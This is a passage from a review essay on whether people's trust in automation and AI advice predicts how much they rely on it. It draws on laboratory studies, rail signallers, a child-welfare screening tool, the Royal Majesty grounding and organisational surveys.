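| Day shift | 7, 8, 9 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Evening shift | 5, 6, 7 | 50, 60, 70 |
| Night shift | 3, 4, 5 | 60, 70, 80 |

*Invented figures.*

Each operator follows ten more recommendations for each point her trust rises, but the day operator trusts the aid most and follows it least. An engineer beside her can check its diagnoses, while the night operator works alone and often has time only to follow the aid. A researcher who surveyed the three in any single month would find a perfect negative correlation and might conclude that trust discourages reliance. Pooling all nine pairs of figures would give a correlation of about −0.3, which is also misleading.

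People who like technology may trust an aid more and use it more than their colleagues do, even if changes in their trust from month to month don't affect how much they use it.

Differences between people matter more to managers who want to know which operators need closer supervision. If managers want to know whether a course that raises operators' trust will also change what they do, it matters more whether a person's reliance changes when her trust does. Lee and See's feedback loop describes changes within a person, so an average correlation of 0.15 between people does not refute it. Such a low correlation does count against using a person's trust score as a substitute for measuring her behaviour.

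There is much less evidence about changes within a person. Lee and Moray's equations and Patton's third experiment suggest that use follows trust over time, at least when trust is compared with self-confidence. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), Cooper, Lim and colleagues had online participants try to detect deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio faked with AI) with advice from an AI. They used a computational model in which trust changes during the task, and found that trust influenced how willing people were to agree with the AI, based on what they expected of its ability.

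That fits the idea that reliance follows trust within a person. However, the trust variable in a computational model may differ from the trust people report. If researchers estimate this variable from people's choices, it will predict those choices partly because it was calculated from them. To test the models' shared claim, researchers also need to ask people about their trust as the task goes on.

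*Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares the trust people report after one problem with whether they accept the AI's recommendation on the next, when it differs from their own first answer. Because the rating comes first, the later decision cannot have influenced it. To isolate changes within a person, a researcher would also have to compare each rating with that person's average. Otherwise, the whole correlation could come from some people being consistently more trusting and more compliant than others.

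### Why the correlations are weak

A weak correlation could mean that trust has little effect on reliance, or that another factor, such as workload, masks its effect. Some of the best evidence on workload comes from trained professionals using conventional automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 active-duty US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In a simulation, the aviators managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. The screen prompted them to do so when their performance slipped.

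Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor their trust after each five-minute trial predicted how much they used it. The kind of task made a large difference, as they chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials but system monitoring in only 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, because a simple correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, well above any of the averages in the earlier table.

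Higher workload does not always make people rely more on automation, and it can change their behaviour without changing their trust. In one study that Patton reviewed, people looked at the automated task less as their workload rose, but they trusted and relied on the automation about as much as before. In another, they looked at the task less and also trusted the automation less, although people usually monitor automation more when they trust it less.

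People may also follow an aid they distrust because the alternatives are worse or harder to reach, as the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* did. Where use is compulsory and everyone complies, reliance does not vary, so trust cannot predict it. These explanations are plausible for many workplaces, but they do not explain the weak correlation that Spillner and colleagues found, because the participants in that study were free to reject the advice and had nothing else to attend to.

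Participants' trust varied little in that study, which is a better explanation for its low correlation. Everyone used the same AI on the same cases, and most people's trust was close to the middle of the scale. A narrow range of trust weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong. For example, halving the spread of trust scores would reduce a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.28. The correlation would probably have been higher if some participants had used an excellent AI and others a terrible one.

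The timing of the questions also matters. Spillner and colleagues asked about trust only once, after 15 decisions. A participant who trusted the AI at first but became suspicious halfway through would give one low rating, even though she had followed most of the early advice. A rating at the end may also result partly from her behaviour. Someone who has just accepted a dozen recommendations might report more trust to make sense of having accepted them.

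Finally, either the questionnaire or the behavioural measure may be unreliable. The questionnaire in Kopka and colleagues' study seems reliable, since answers to its items were highly consistent. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the behavioural measure may have been the less reliable one, because each participant made only 15 decisions. If every participant had had a 73 per cent chance of agreeing with the AI on each case, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points. Some cases were presumably easier than others, which makes the part due to luck smaller. Still, much of the difference between participants may have been due to luck, which no questionnaire could have predicted.

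The true relationship in that study is therefore probably stronger than 0.25. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are distinct, partly because the correlation between them is well below the 0.5 or 0.7 that researchers often expect between two measures of the same thing. That comparison is weak evidence because the behavioural measure is so noisy. Their conclusion is better supported by the finding that knowledge of the subject affected trust but not reliance, while choosing first affected reliance on wrong advice but not overall trust.

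Researchers can fix the easier of these problems by asking about trust more often and collecting more decisions from each person. They can also record workload and what else participants could have done, so that no one has to guess afterwards whether these explain the results.

### What shapes trust and what trust causes

Even a strong correlation within one person would not prove that her trust caused her reliance. Sheridan suggested in 1989 that reliance may instead cause trust, because people want to trust the things they depend on. A third factor may also change both. For example, a run of correct diagnoses from the aid could raise an operator's trust and separately get her into the habit of accepting its advice.

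Some experiments use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. Patton cites three studies in which reliability seemed to affect dependence partly through trust. These findings support the models, but if the researchers assigned people to more and less reliable automation, they controlled its reliability but not people's trust. Anything else that changed along with trust, such as a habit of accepting advice, could account for some of the effect attributed to trust.

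The large meta-analyses of trust, which pool results from many studies, also leave open whether reported trust predicts reliance, because they examine what shapes trust. Hancock and colleagues published one on trust in robots in 2011, and Schaefer and colleagues (2016) extended the work to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*. Across the 16 studies in the 2016 analysis, the factors examined had an average correlation of 0.34 with trust. The correlation was stronger for features of the automation (0.41) than for features of the person (0.16), and there were too few results to estimate the effect of the environment. The 0.34 is not a correlation between trust and reliance, nor is it evidence that raising trust makes people follow an aid.

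The most direct way to test what trust causes is to change it while keeping the aid and the task the same. A driving experiment by Körber and colleagues, as described by Jieun Lee, came close by varying the introductory information drivers received about an automated driving system. Drivers who read information that promoted trust relied on the system to a different degree from the others and paid less attention. This is better evidence of an effect of trust than a correlation across people, although the information may also have changed what drivers thought the system could do.

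A similar experiment could test reliance on AI advice in professional work. Doctors would all see the same recommendations and accuracy record, but only some would hear that respected colleagues liked the system. The researchers would ask about trust and expected accuracy before the first case, then record which recommendations each doctor checked, accepted or rejected. If the doctors who heard the praise reported more trust but did not expect higher accuracy, and they accepted more of the advice, the result would be hard to explain unless trust affected reliance.

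## Observation of working systems and accident investigations

Most participants in the studies described so far were new to the system and had little to lose if it failed. People who use an aid in their jobs know how it tends to behave, work beside colleagues who also use it, and may be held responsible when something goes wrong. Evidence about them comes mainly from observations of them at work and from accident investigations. Much of it concerns conventional automation rather than AI advice.

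### Ninety minutes beside a signaller

On parts of the British rail network, Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets the routes for timetabled trains and decides which should go first when some are late. ARS is conventional automation, and it carries out its decisions unless a signaller stops it. The signaller can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so the signaller has to judge from experience when to step in.

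Human-factors researchers observed 21 signallers who worked with this system in four signalling centres. All were men with at least five years' experience of it. Three happened to be on duty twice, so there were 24 observations, three at each of eight workstations. Each observation ran from 4:30 to 6 p.m., and the observer recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds, giving 1,080 entries per session. Afterwards the signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS", on a five-point scale.

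| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest and highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, with no signalling activity | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | under 1–21% |

*Signallers at one centre also spent some time watching level crossings on camera.*

The men differed widely even at the same workstation, where they handled almost identical traffic. On average they rated their overall trust in the system as neutral, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. All agreed that it performed well in normal running, but they thought it coped badly with disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Yet only one chose not to use it. The rest let it set most of the routes, so professionals can evidently rely heavily on a system they do not especially trust.

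The researchers compared each signaller with the others who had worked at the same workstation, to separate differences between individuals from differences between workstations. After excluding repeat observations and two sessions with serious disruption, they classed eight men as low interveners and five as high. The low interveners reported more trust, as the laboratory research would predict. They were also more likely to say that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, that it gave them information about its planned actions, and that they could rely on it to work properly. The high interveners were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three statements about the system's competence.

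The researchers concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. The evidence for that ranking is weaker than the evidence that understanding goes with less intervention. Understanding ranked higher because two of its three statements separated the groups, compared with one of the six about reliability and competence. The t statistic, which divides the difference between two groups by the uncertainty in it, was 2.85 and 2.78 for the two statements about understanding and 2.43 for the statement about relying on the system to function. These values are close, and 13 men are too few to settle which matters more.

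When researchers compare two groups on 19 statements, about one difference should look significant by chance alone. Seven differences were significant in the comparison for intervention, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The seven are not independent confirmations, however, because a man who dislikes the system may rate it poorly on every statement. Men who had a lot of quiet time differed significantly from men who had little on only two statements, which is close to what chance would produce. The men who monitored most did not differ significantly from those who monitored least on any statement, although laboratory studies have found that people watch automation less when they trust it more.

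The difference in overall trust between low and high interveners works out to a d of about 1.4, which is very large. But the groups were so small that only a difference above about 1.25 would have been statistically significant, so the true difference is probably smaller than 1.4.

Ninety minutes may also be too short to establish a signaller's habits. One signaller worked at the same workstation on two days without problems and intervened far more on one day than the other. The researchers treated interventions as disuse of the automation but did not record whether each one was needed. A signaller who intervenes because the system is about to hold an express behind a slow train may be relying on it appropriately. Each signaller filled in the questionnaire only once, so it is unclear whether signallers intervene less because they understand the system or come to understand it by letting it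 run.

### Why reliability can drop out of the results

Experimenters often give some people a good aid and others a poor one, but the signallers all used the same system, which had run successfully for decades. A railway would not keep a signalling system that failed one time in three. When everyone agrees that a system performs well in normal running, their answers about its performance cannot explain why some intervene more than others.

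Laboratory and field researchers could reach opposite conclusions even if the people they studied followed the same rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that operators leave 0.8A + 4U per cent of the work to a system, where A is its accuracy as a percentage and U is how well they understand it, from 1 to 5. In a laboratory, one group gets an aid that is 60 per cent accurate and the other gets one that is 90 per cent accurate, so accuracy changes reliance by 24 points. The participants are all beginners whose understanding is 1 or 2, so understanding changes reliance by only 4 points. In a control room, accuracy varies between 98 and 99 per cent and understanding from 1 to 5. Accuracy now changes reliance by less than one point, and understanding changes it by 16. The laboratory researcher would conclude that accuracy matters more, and the field researcher that understanding does.

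The signaller study therefore does not show that professionals are indifferent to reliability. Signallers would presumably intervene more if the system began sending trains the wrong way, however well they understood it. The finding is still useful to managers because even trained staff differ in how well they understand the system, and a training course or a display of the next planned route might improve their understanding.

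The "lumberjack effect" is the laboratory finding that more automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) questioned whether this holds in complex real-world settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the critique did not rest on a proper test. A study in a realistic setting can disprove a laboratory effect only if it includes the conditions that are supposed to produce it.

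### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child maltreatment the county should investigate. They see a risk score that a statistical model calculates from public records. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

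The screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. At least some of the time, these professionals relied on the tool appropriately in work where errors can be terrible. They may have been able to do so because they also knew what the caller had alleged, which gave them a basis for doubting a score that did not fit.

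The comparison has limits. The corrected score is an estimate, so a screener who departed from a wrong score did not necessarily make the right decision about the child. The researchers also studied decisions and not attitudes, so it is unclear whether the screeners trusted the tool less in those cases or just had better information. Finally, the tool was an early statistical model, and a wrong number may be easier to doubt than fluent but mistaken reasoning from a current AI system.

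Recent reviews of AI advice do not fill the gap, because they may leave out this kind of evidence by design. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants to examine automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's recommendation over one's own judgement or better information. They included only quantitative experiments in peer-reviewed journals, which would rule out an observational study of a working hotline. They found that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions, and that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when they put more effort into checking them.

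### What surrounds the decision to rely

Signallers and screeners do not start with an open choice about whether to rely on an aid, whereas in most of the models a person assesses the aid and then decides. Automated Route Setting keeps setting routes without the signaller's input, so relying on it means doing nothing and declining it takes work. Signallers rarely switch it off altogether, and usually only in extreme disruption. A signaller who distrusts it can still show this by intervening more often, but a researcher who recorded only whether the system was on would see almost no variation.

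A rule that requires a supervisor's approval for overrides can produce compliance in much the same way. A screener who thinks a high score is wrong can accept it without consequences for herself, or find a supervisor and defend her view. If she has only slight doubts, she may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Her compliance then depends on how busy the supervisor is and how he usually reacts, neither of which measures her trust in the tool. Needing approval may also make overriding easier for some people, because the supervisor shares the responsibility if the decision goes wrong.

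Lee and See's model allows for such influences but does not predict their strength. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found people are more likely to overtrust automation when its output is harder to verify. An observer who saw only people's decisions might blame overtrust when the cause was partly a lack of time or of a usable way to check the output.

The influence of colleagues is harder to observe in 90 minutes because it builds up over weeks of shared shifts. Accident investigations can reveal more about it, since investigators interview everyone involved and reconstruct what each person knew.

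### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The accident involved trained professionals using conventional automation.

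An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. It chirped for one second and from then on displayed two small codes, SOL and DR. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimates, which did not account for wind or current.

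Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest for more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours Lee and See give. The drift averaged only about half a mile an hour, while the ship was travelling at roughly 14 to 19 miles an hour.

To detect bad position data, the autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead reckoning, and would sound an alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers relied on the alarm's silence. They also plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they used coordinates from the faulty receiver, so this check could not reveal the error either.

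The ship also had Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used stations on land and was independent of the GPS. It showed the ship's true position when the officers looked at it after the grounding. The second officer said he regarded it as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at five and six o'clock on the last evening and found their positions about a mile apart. That is difficult to believe, because if the drift had been steady, the gap would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB found no sign of a fault in the Loran-C and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

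The same evening, the chief officer expected to pass the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A target appeared on the radar at about the right time, bearing and distance. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, but took it for the entrance buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. When the captain asked whether the ship had passed the entrance buoy, the chief officer said it had.

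The second officer took over at eight o'clock. He never found the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. The captain visited the bridge twice during this watch, looked at the chart and the map display, and left satisfied. At 10:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and five minutes later it ran aground.

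The NTSB gave a probable cause in four parts:

- the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated features of the bridge
- the cruise line's failure to train them properly in those features
- deficiencies in the system's design and installation and in the procedures for using it
- the second officer's failure to act after several signs that the ship was off course

The investigation concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It suggested that they may have thought cross-checking unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. This explanation is about trust and fits Lee and See's feedback loop, but it fits the second officer less well. He had joined the ship on 1 May and had never before worked on one with an integrated bridge system, so he had less than six weeks' experience of the GPS's record. If years of reliability persuaded him,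 he must have learned about them from other people.

### What the crew could see

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell the voyage from the crew's perspective and emphasize this social influence. The second officer had watched everyone on the bridge, including the captain, navigate by the map and the GPS. Each time the captain checked the ship's progress and changed nothing, he may have seemed to confirm that all was well. The officers' reports about the buoys, in turn, reassured the captain. Two people can strengthen each other's confidence in this way without either having independent evidence, and a model of one person and one aid would not include this effect.

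The warning codes were easy to overlook. They appeared on a display measuring about 7.5 by 9 centimetres, on a chart table behind a curtain, in characters about a sixth the size of the coordinates beside them. An officer who went there to read off a position would find one displayed. The brief chirp had sounded during a busy departure, around the time the harbour pilot was leaving the ship. To compare the GPS with the Loran-C, an officer had to work out how far apart two sets of numbers were, or plot both. An international convention and the equipment manual called for cross-checking, but the captain's own bridge procedures did not mention it.

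Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that earlier faults had also led the crew to believe that a stable map was a good map. When the satellite signal was briefly obstructed, the map used to jump about on the radar screen and the position alarm would usually sound. Workers had moved the antenna four months before the accident to reduce this. In the terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the crew were using a cue that was relevant to one kind of failure but useless for another. They needed to know that the GPS could fail without the map moving, and telling them to trust it less would not have taught them this.

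Hindsight makes the crew's errors look more obvious than they were. A reader of the official report knows from its first page that the ship is heading for a shoal, so the red lights and the missing buoy look like warnings. For the second officer, the missing buoy was one small oddity on an otherwise normal evening. Dekker (2002) urges investigators to work out why people's actions made sense to them at the time, instead of judging them for not doing what hindsight shows they should have done.

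That is a good corrective. It can explain why the second officer was not alarmed when he failed to find the buoy, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why he told the captain that he had seen it. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have amounted to reporting the ship's position. But the captain could already read the position off the display. He was asking about the buoy to check the display against something outside it, and the officer's answer deprived him of that check.

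Lützhöft and Dekker also complain that accident reports end up blaming people's motivation. That is only partly fair here, since two of the four parts of the probable cause concern the company's training and the system's design. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the investigators concentrated on automation and neglected basic seamanship. This is also overstated, because one of the four parts is the second officer's failure to act on what the lookouts told him.

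### Whether overtrust can explain an accident

The NTSB's word "overreliance" describes what the officers did. Other writers go further and say that people in such accidents trusted the automation too much or had become complacent. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) object to this kind of explanation. They use "folk model" to mean an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. Taking complacency as their main example, they argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things researchers can measure. They also argue that folk models cannot be falsified, and that people easily stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for.

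Applied to the *Royal Majesty*, the objection is that the explanation can be circular. An investigator infers from the officers' failure to cross-check the GPS that they trusted it too much, then cites that trust to explain the failure. The failure is his only evidence for the trust, so citing the trust adds nothing. If the officers had checked the Loran-C every hour, he would have called their trust appropriate, and no behaviour could have shown him to be wrong.

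In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended trust, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on) as scientific concepts. They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three, and rejected the charge that the concepts cannot be falsified. Researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiology and self-reports, and can distinguish them from performance.

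They are right about falsifiability. If a researcher records people's trust before they decide whether to follow an aid, the prediction that trusting people will rely on it more can fail, and the weak correlations in laboratory studies show that it often comes close to failing. But this defence does not cover accidents in which nobody measured trust beforehand. On the *Royal Majesty*, the only evidence of the officers' attitudes apart from their behaviour is what they said afterwards. The chief officer, for example, said that the displays had made it seem unnecessary to confirm the buoy. Such testimony partly avoids the circularity of inferring trust from the behaviour it is meant to explain, but the officers had careers to protect, and one of them had misinformed his captain about a buoy.

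Even if testimony were reliable, accident investigations would have a selection problem, because they cover the voyages that end badly. Suppose that crews skip the cross-check on 900 voyages out of 1,000, that the GPS fails silently on one voyage in a hundred, and that a ship runs aground whenever both happen. There will be nine groundings, and the crew will have skipped the check in every one. Crews also skipped it on 891 of the 991 safe voyages, or about 90 per cent. Skipping the check is dangerous in this example, but investigators could not tell how dangerous from the groundings alone. They would also need to know what crews do when nothing goes wrong, which is the kind of information the observers in the signalling centres recorded.

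The wording also matters outside research, where a related label, "loss of situation awareness", has appeared in court cases and inquests as an accusation against the people involved. Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. For the *Royal Majesty*, that would mean reporting that the officers took every plotted position from one receiver, and that the alarm they relied on compared two estimates from the same instruments. The NTSB already took this approach when it recommended that navigation systems compare independent position receivers and that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them. Either change might have prevented the grounding, regardless of how much the officers trusted the GPS.

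## Surveys and interviews in organisations

Survey researchers ask people how much they trust AI, what risks they see in it and whether they intend to use it. They ask in advance, whereas nobody asked the officers of the *Royal Majesty* how much they trusted the GPS before it failed. Most of this research concerns AI rather than older automation, and some of the respondents are doctors and nurses. However, surveys record only what people say they will do, and researchers usually collect every answer in one questionnaire on one day.

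### How trust and risk joined the acceptance models

Many of these surveys build on technology-acceptance models, which explain why people take up new technology. Davis's Technology Acceptance Model of 1989 predicts a person's intention to use a system from how useful and easy to use it seems. In 2003 Venkatesh and colleagues combined this with several rival models in the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. It adds social influence (pressure from people whose opinion matters to the user) and practical support such as training.

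Neither model originally included trust or perceived risk. Researchers added them later, partly to explain why people hesitated to use online services such as internet banking. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Orthopedic Practice*, a survey of orthopaedic doctors, is a typical example. Doctors had a more favourable attitude to AI if they found it useful (coefficient 0.27), found it easy to use (0.18) or trusted it.

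Those coefficients come from a path model. The researcher asks several questions about each factor, combines the answers into a score, and draws arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects. The direction of each arrow is the researcher's assumption. Software then estimates a coefficient for the strength of each link. Suppose the coefficient from perceived risk to intention is −0.3. If one person's perceived risk is a standard deviation higher than another's, and they match on the other predictors, her intention will tend to be 0.3 standard deviations lower.

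### What employees and clinicians report

Musau (2026), in *The Influence Battle*, surveyed 297 US employees who used AI at work or expected to, asking about four kinds of risk from AI: poor performance, loss of privacy, psychological harm and wasted time. Perceived risk was negatively associated with the intention to adopt AI (coefficient −0.38), while social influence was positively associated with it (0.33). Trust in the organisation's top management had almost no association with intention (0.02). The model explained 44 per cent of the variation in intention.

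Social influence also weakened the link between risk and intention. Musau's coefficients imply a link of about −0.52 for employees who feel social influence one standard deviation below average, and −0.24 for those one standard deviation above. Musau recommends that employers recruit respected colleagues to champion AI. In high-stakes work that could backfire, because champions may persuade a nurse, for example, to use a diagnostic system despite her well-founded worries about it.

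Employees who trusted management intended to use AI somewhat more (r = 0.22). They also perceived less risk and reported more social influence. If we multiply those correlations by the model's coefficients, about 0.11 of the 0.22 comes through perceived risk, 0.08 through social influence and only 0.02 directly from trust. Trust in management may therefore matter because it makes AI seem less risky. Musau raises this possibility but did not include that path in the model.

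Among healthcare staff, acceptance of AI was more strongly associated with trust in the AI than with perceived risk. In *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*, Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues (2026) surveyed 182 people, most of them nurses, doctors, dentists or pharmacists. Three-quarters had no experience of AI or training in it. Trust had a direct coefficient of 0.45 with acceptance, compared with −0.14 for perceived risk. Trust was also linked to acceptance indirectly, through perceived risk, perceived benefit and respondents' general view of AI's effect on the profession. The direct and indirect links add up to about 0.85, of which the route through perceived risk contributes only 0.04.

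A survey in a neighbouring country produced nearly the opposite result. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, trust had a coefficient of 0.02 with the intention to use AI, while perceived risk had one of −0.19 and knowledge of AI one of 0.51. Saudi staff may differ from those in the Emirates, but the two studies also used different models. The Saudi model treats expected usefulness, ease of use and social influence as separate predictors alongside trust. Alsalloum and colleagues counted similar questions as part of acceptance, the outcome they were predicting. A trusting nurse who also finds AI useful would therefore strengthen trust's coefficient in the Emirati model but could weaken it in the Saudi one, so it makes little sense to compare the two coefficients directly.

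### Whether risk lowers trust or trust lowers risk

Alsalloum and colleagues treated trust as a cause of perceived risk. Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, treated perceived risk as the cause. They surveyed 697 members of the public in China and reasoned that people who see more danger in medical AI find it harder to believe the technology is dependable. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* again treats trust as the cause. In that study, 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings, then rated their trust in it and the risk of following its recommendation.

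| Source | Respondents | Arrow between trust and risk | Trust to acceptance or intention | Risk to acceptance or intention |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Musau | US employees | None | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| Alsalloum and colleagues | Health practitioners, UAE | Trust to risk, −0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Gu and Zhang | Public, China | Risk to trust, −0.24 | 0.40 | No direct arrow |
| *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* | Online participants | Trust to risk, −0.20 | Not in the model | Not in the model |

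*Direct path coefficients. Musau's figure is for trust in management, and the last row is for trust in the adviser's competence.*

Data collected at one time can fit equally well whether perceived risk lowers trust or trust lowers perceived risk. Suppose trust correlates at −0.3 with perceived risk and at 0.5 with the intention to use an aid. If risk lowers trust, and trust then raises intention, risk and intention should correlate at −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15. If trust instead lowers risk and separately raises intention, the expected correlation is also −0.15, so finding that value would not show which account is right. Gu and Zhang's model fitted their data well, and Alsalloum and colleagues' model fitted theirs only moderately. This difference does not favour Gu and Zhang's causal direction, because fit depends on the whole model and the two surveys asked different questions.

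The direction of cause between perceived risk and trust matters to anyone trying to change behaviour. If perceived risk lowers trust, operators should trust the aid more after their plant fits a relief valve. If trust lowers perceived risk, the valve may not affect trust, but a respected colleague's praise for the aid could make operators feel safer although the plant is no safer. There may also be no causal link, if questions about the risk of depending on an aid mostly measure low trust.

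The researchers in the financial study write that their results suggest but do not prove that trust reduces perceived risk. They randomly assigned people to eight versions of the adviser, which varied in name, picture and style of conversation. The more human versions seemed more human, but people trusted all eight about equally. The link between trust and perceived risk therefore comes from differences that participants brought with them or developed during the session, not from anything the researchers controlled. The link was also weak, as the whole model explained only 7 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Trust based on the adviser's warmth did not reliably lower perceived risk.

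Larger samples do not show whether perceived risk causes distrust or distrust causes perceived risk. *Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 109,758 participants, tests a path from perceived risk to distrust and from distrust to consumers' resistance. A sample of that size makes the correlations precise, but they are still compatible with either direction. *Trust and Risk Management Interplay*, a review of 45 papers on digital services, concludes that trust and perceived risk each affect the other. That is plausible, and it would explain why researchers find support for whichever direction they test.

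A researcher could separate the two by changing one factor and leaving the other alone. In the virtual-ramp experiment, a longer drop left trust in the aid about the same, which counts against the idea that situational risk affects trust. Researchers could test whether trust affects perceived risk by adding questions about perceived risk to the experiment proposed earlier, in which only some doctors hear that colleagues like the aid. Telling some doctors that the aid had become more accurate would not work, because it would change both trust and the risk of depending on the aid.

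Where experiments are impractical, researchers can survey the same people several times. Suppose operators rate their trust in an aid and the risk they perceive every month for a year. If perceived risk affects trust, an operator who perceives more risk than usual in March should trust the aid less in April, even allowing for how much she trusted it in March. If trust affects perceived risk, low trust in March should predict higher perceived risk in April. These patterns can still mislead, because a near miss in March might raise perceived risk at once and reduce trust over several weeks, making it look as if the rise in perceived risk had caused the loss of trust.

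### Asking for cause and effect in one questionnaire

Most of these surveys are also vulnerable to common-method bias. When the same person rates the supposed cause and the supposed effect in one sitting, the two ratings can correlate for reasons unrelated to the theory. For example, the respondent may be in a good mood, like AI in general, or want their answers to seem consistent.

If a general liking for AI accounts for a quarter of the variation in each of people's ratings of trust and intention, and what remains of the two ratings correlates at only 0.2, the ratings themselves will correlate at 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.4, twice as high. The bias can also mask a negative link between trust and perceived risk, because people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both, which pushes the correlation upwards.

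Researchers often check for this with Harman's test, which checks whether a single factor accounts for most of the variation in all the answers. One factor explained 36 per cent in Alsalloum and colleagues' study, below their limit of 50, and 39 per cent in Gu and Zhang's, just below their limit of 40. Passing the test is weak reassurance, because the shared factor in the invented example doubles a correlation while explaining only 25 per cent of the variation. Gu and Zhang acknowledge that the test is not very sensitive and added a stricter one, in which a shared factor accounted for roughly 11 to 25 per cent of the variation in each answer. Musau checked only whether the predictors overlapped with one another, which cannot show whether their links with intention are inflated.

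Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, show how much stronger the links between measures can look when the same person provides them all. They asked 285 US adults to judge advice about financial decisions, and set the style of the advice, its stated source and the kind of decision. These features explained 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in each of three outcomes, including intended reliance. Adding participants' own ratings of the advice, including their trust, raised the figure for intended reliance to 83 per cent.

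Some of that increase is expected because a person's opinion of the advice is more closely related to her decision than the style of the text is. But the questions were also very similar. Participants rated whether they would trust the advice in the situation described and whether they would feel comfortable following it. Few people would answer yes to one and no to the other. In studies that recorded whether people actually followed AI advice, trust predicted only 6 to 14 per cent of the variation. Asking about trust one month and using the aid's log to measure reliance the next would remove much of the inflation.

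### Intending to use an aid and following its advice

Even an accurate measure of intention may not show whether a control room operator will follow a particular recommendation. An operator can fully intend to consult a decision aid on every shift and still refuse to shut down the reactor when the aid recommends it. Musau also asked employees whether they intended to adopt AI without naming a system, so one person may have pictured a tool for drafting emails and another a program that screens loan applications.

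Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, found that clinicians' trust depended on how ill the patient was. They surveyed 57 staff, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments at one US health system. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 47 per cent for one who was deteriorating and 44 per cent for one who was critically ill. A single question about trust in medical AI would not have shown this difference. The clinicians may have trusted AI less because the stakes were higher, or because they expected it to be less accurate in complicated cases. They were answering about hypothetical patients, and most had never used AI in their clinical work.

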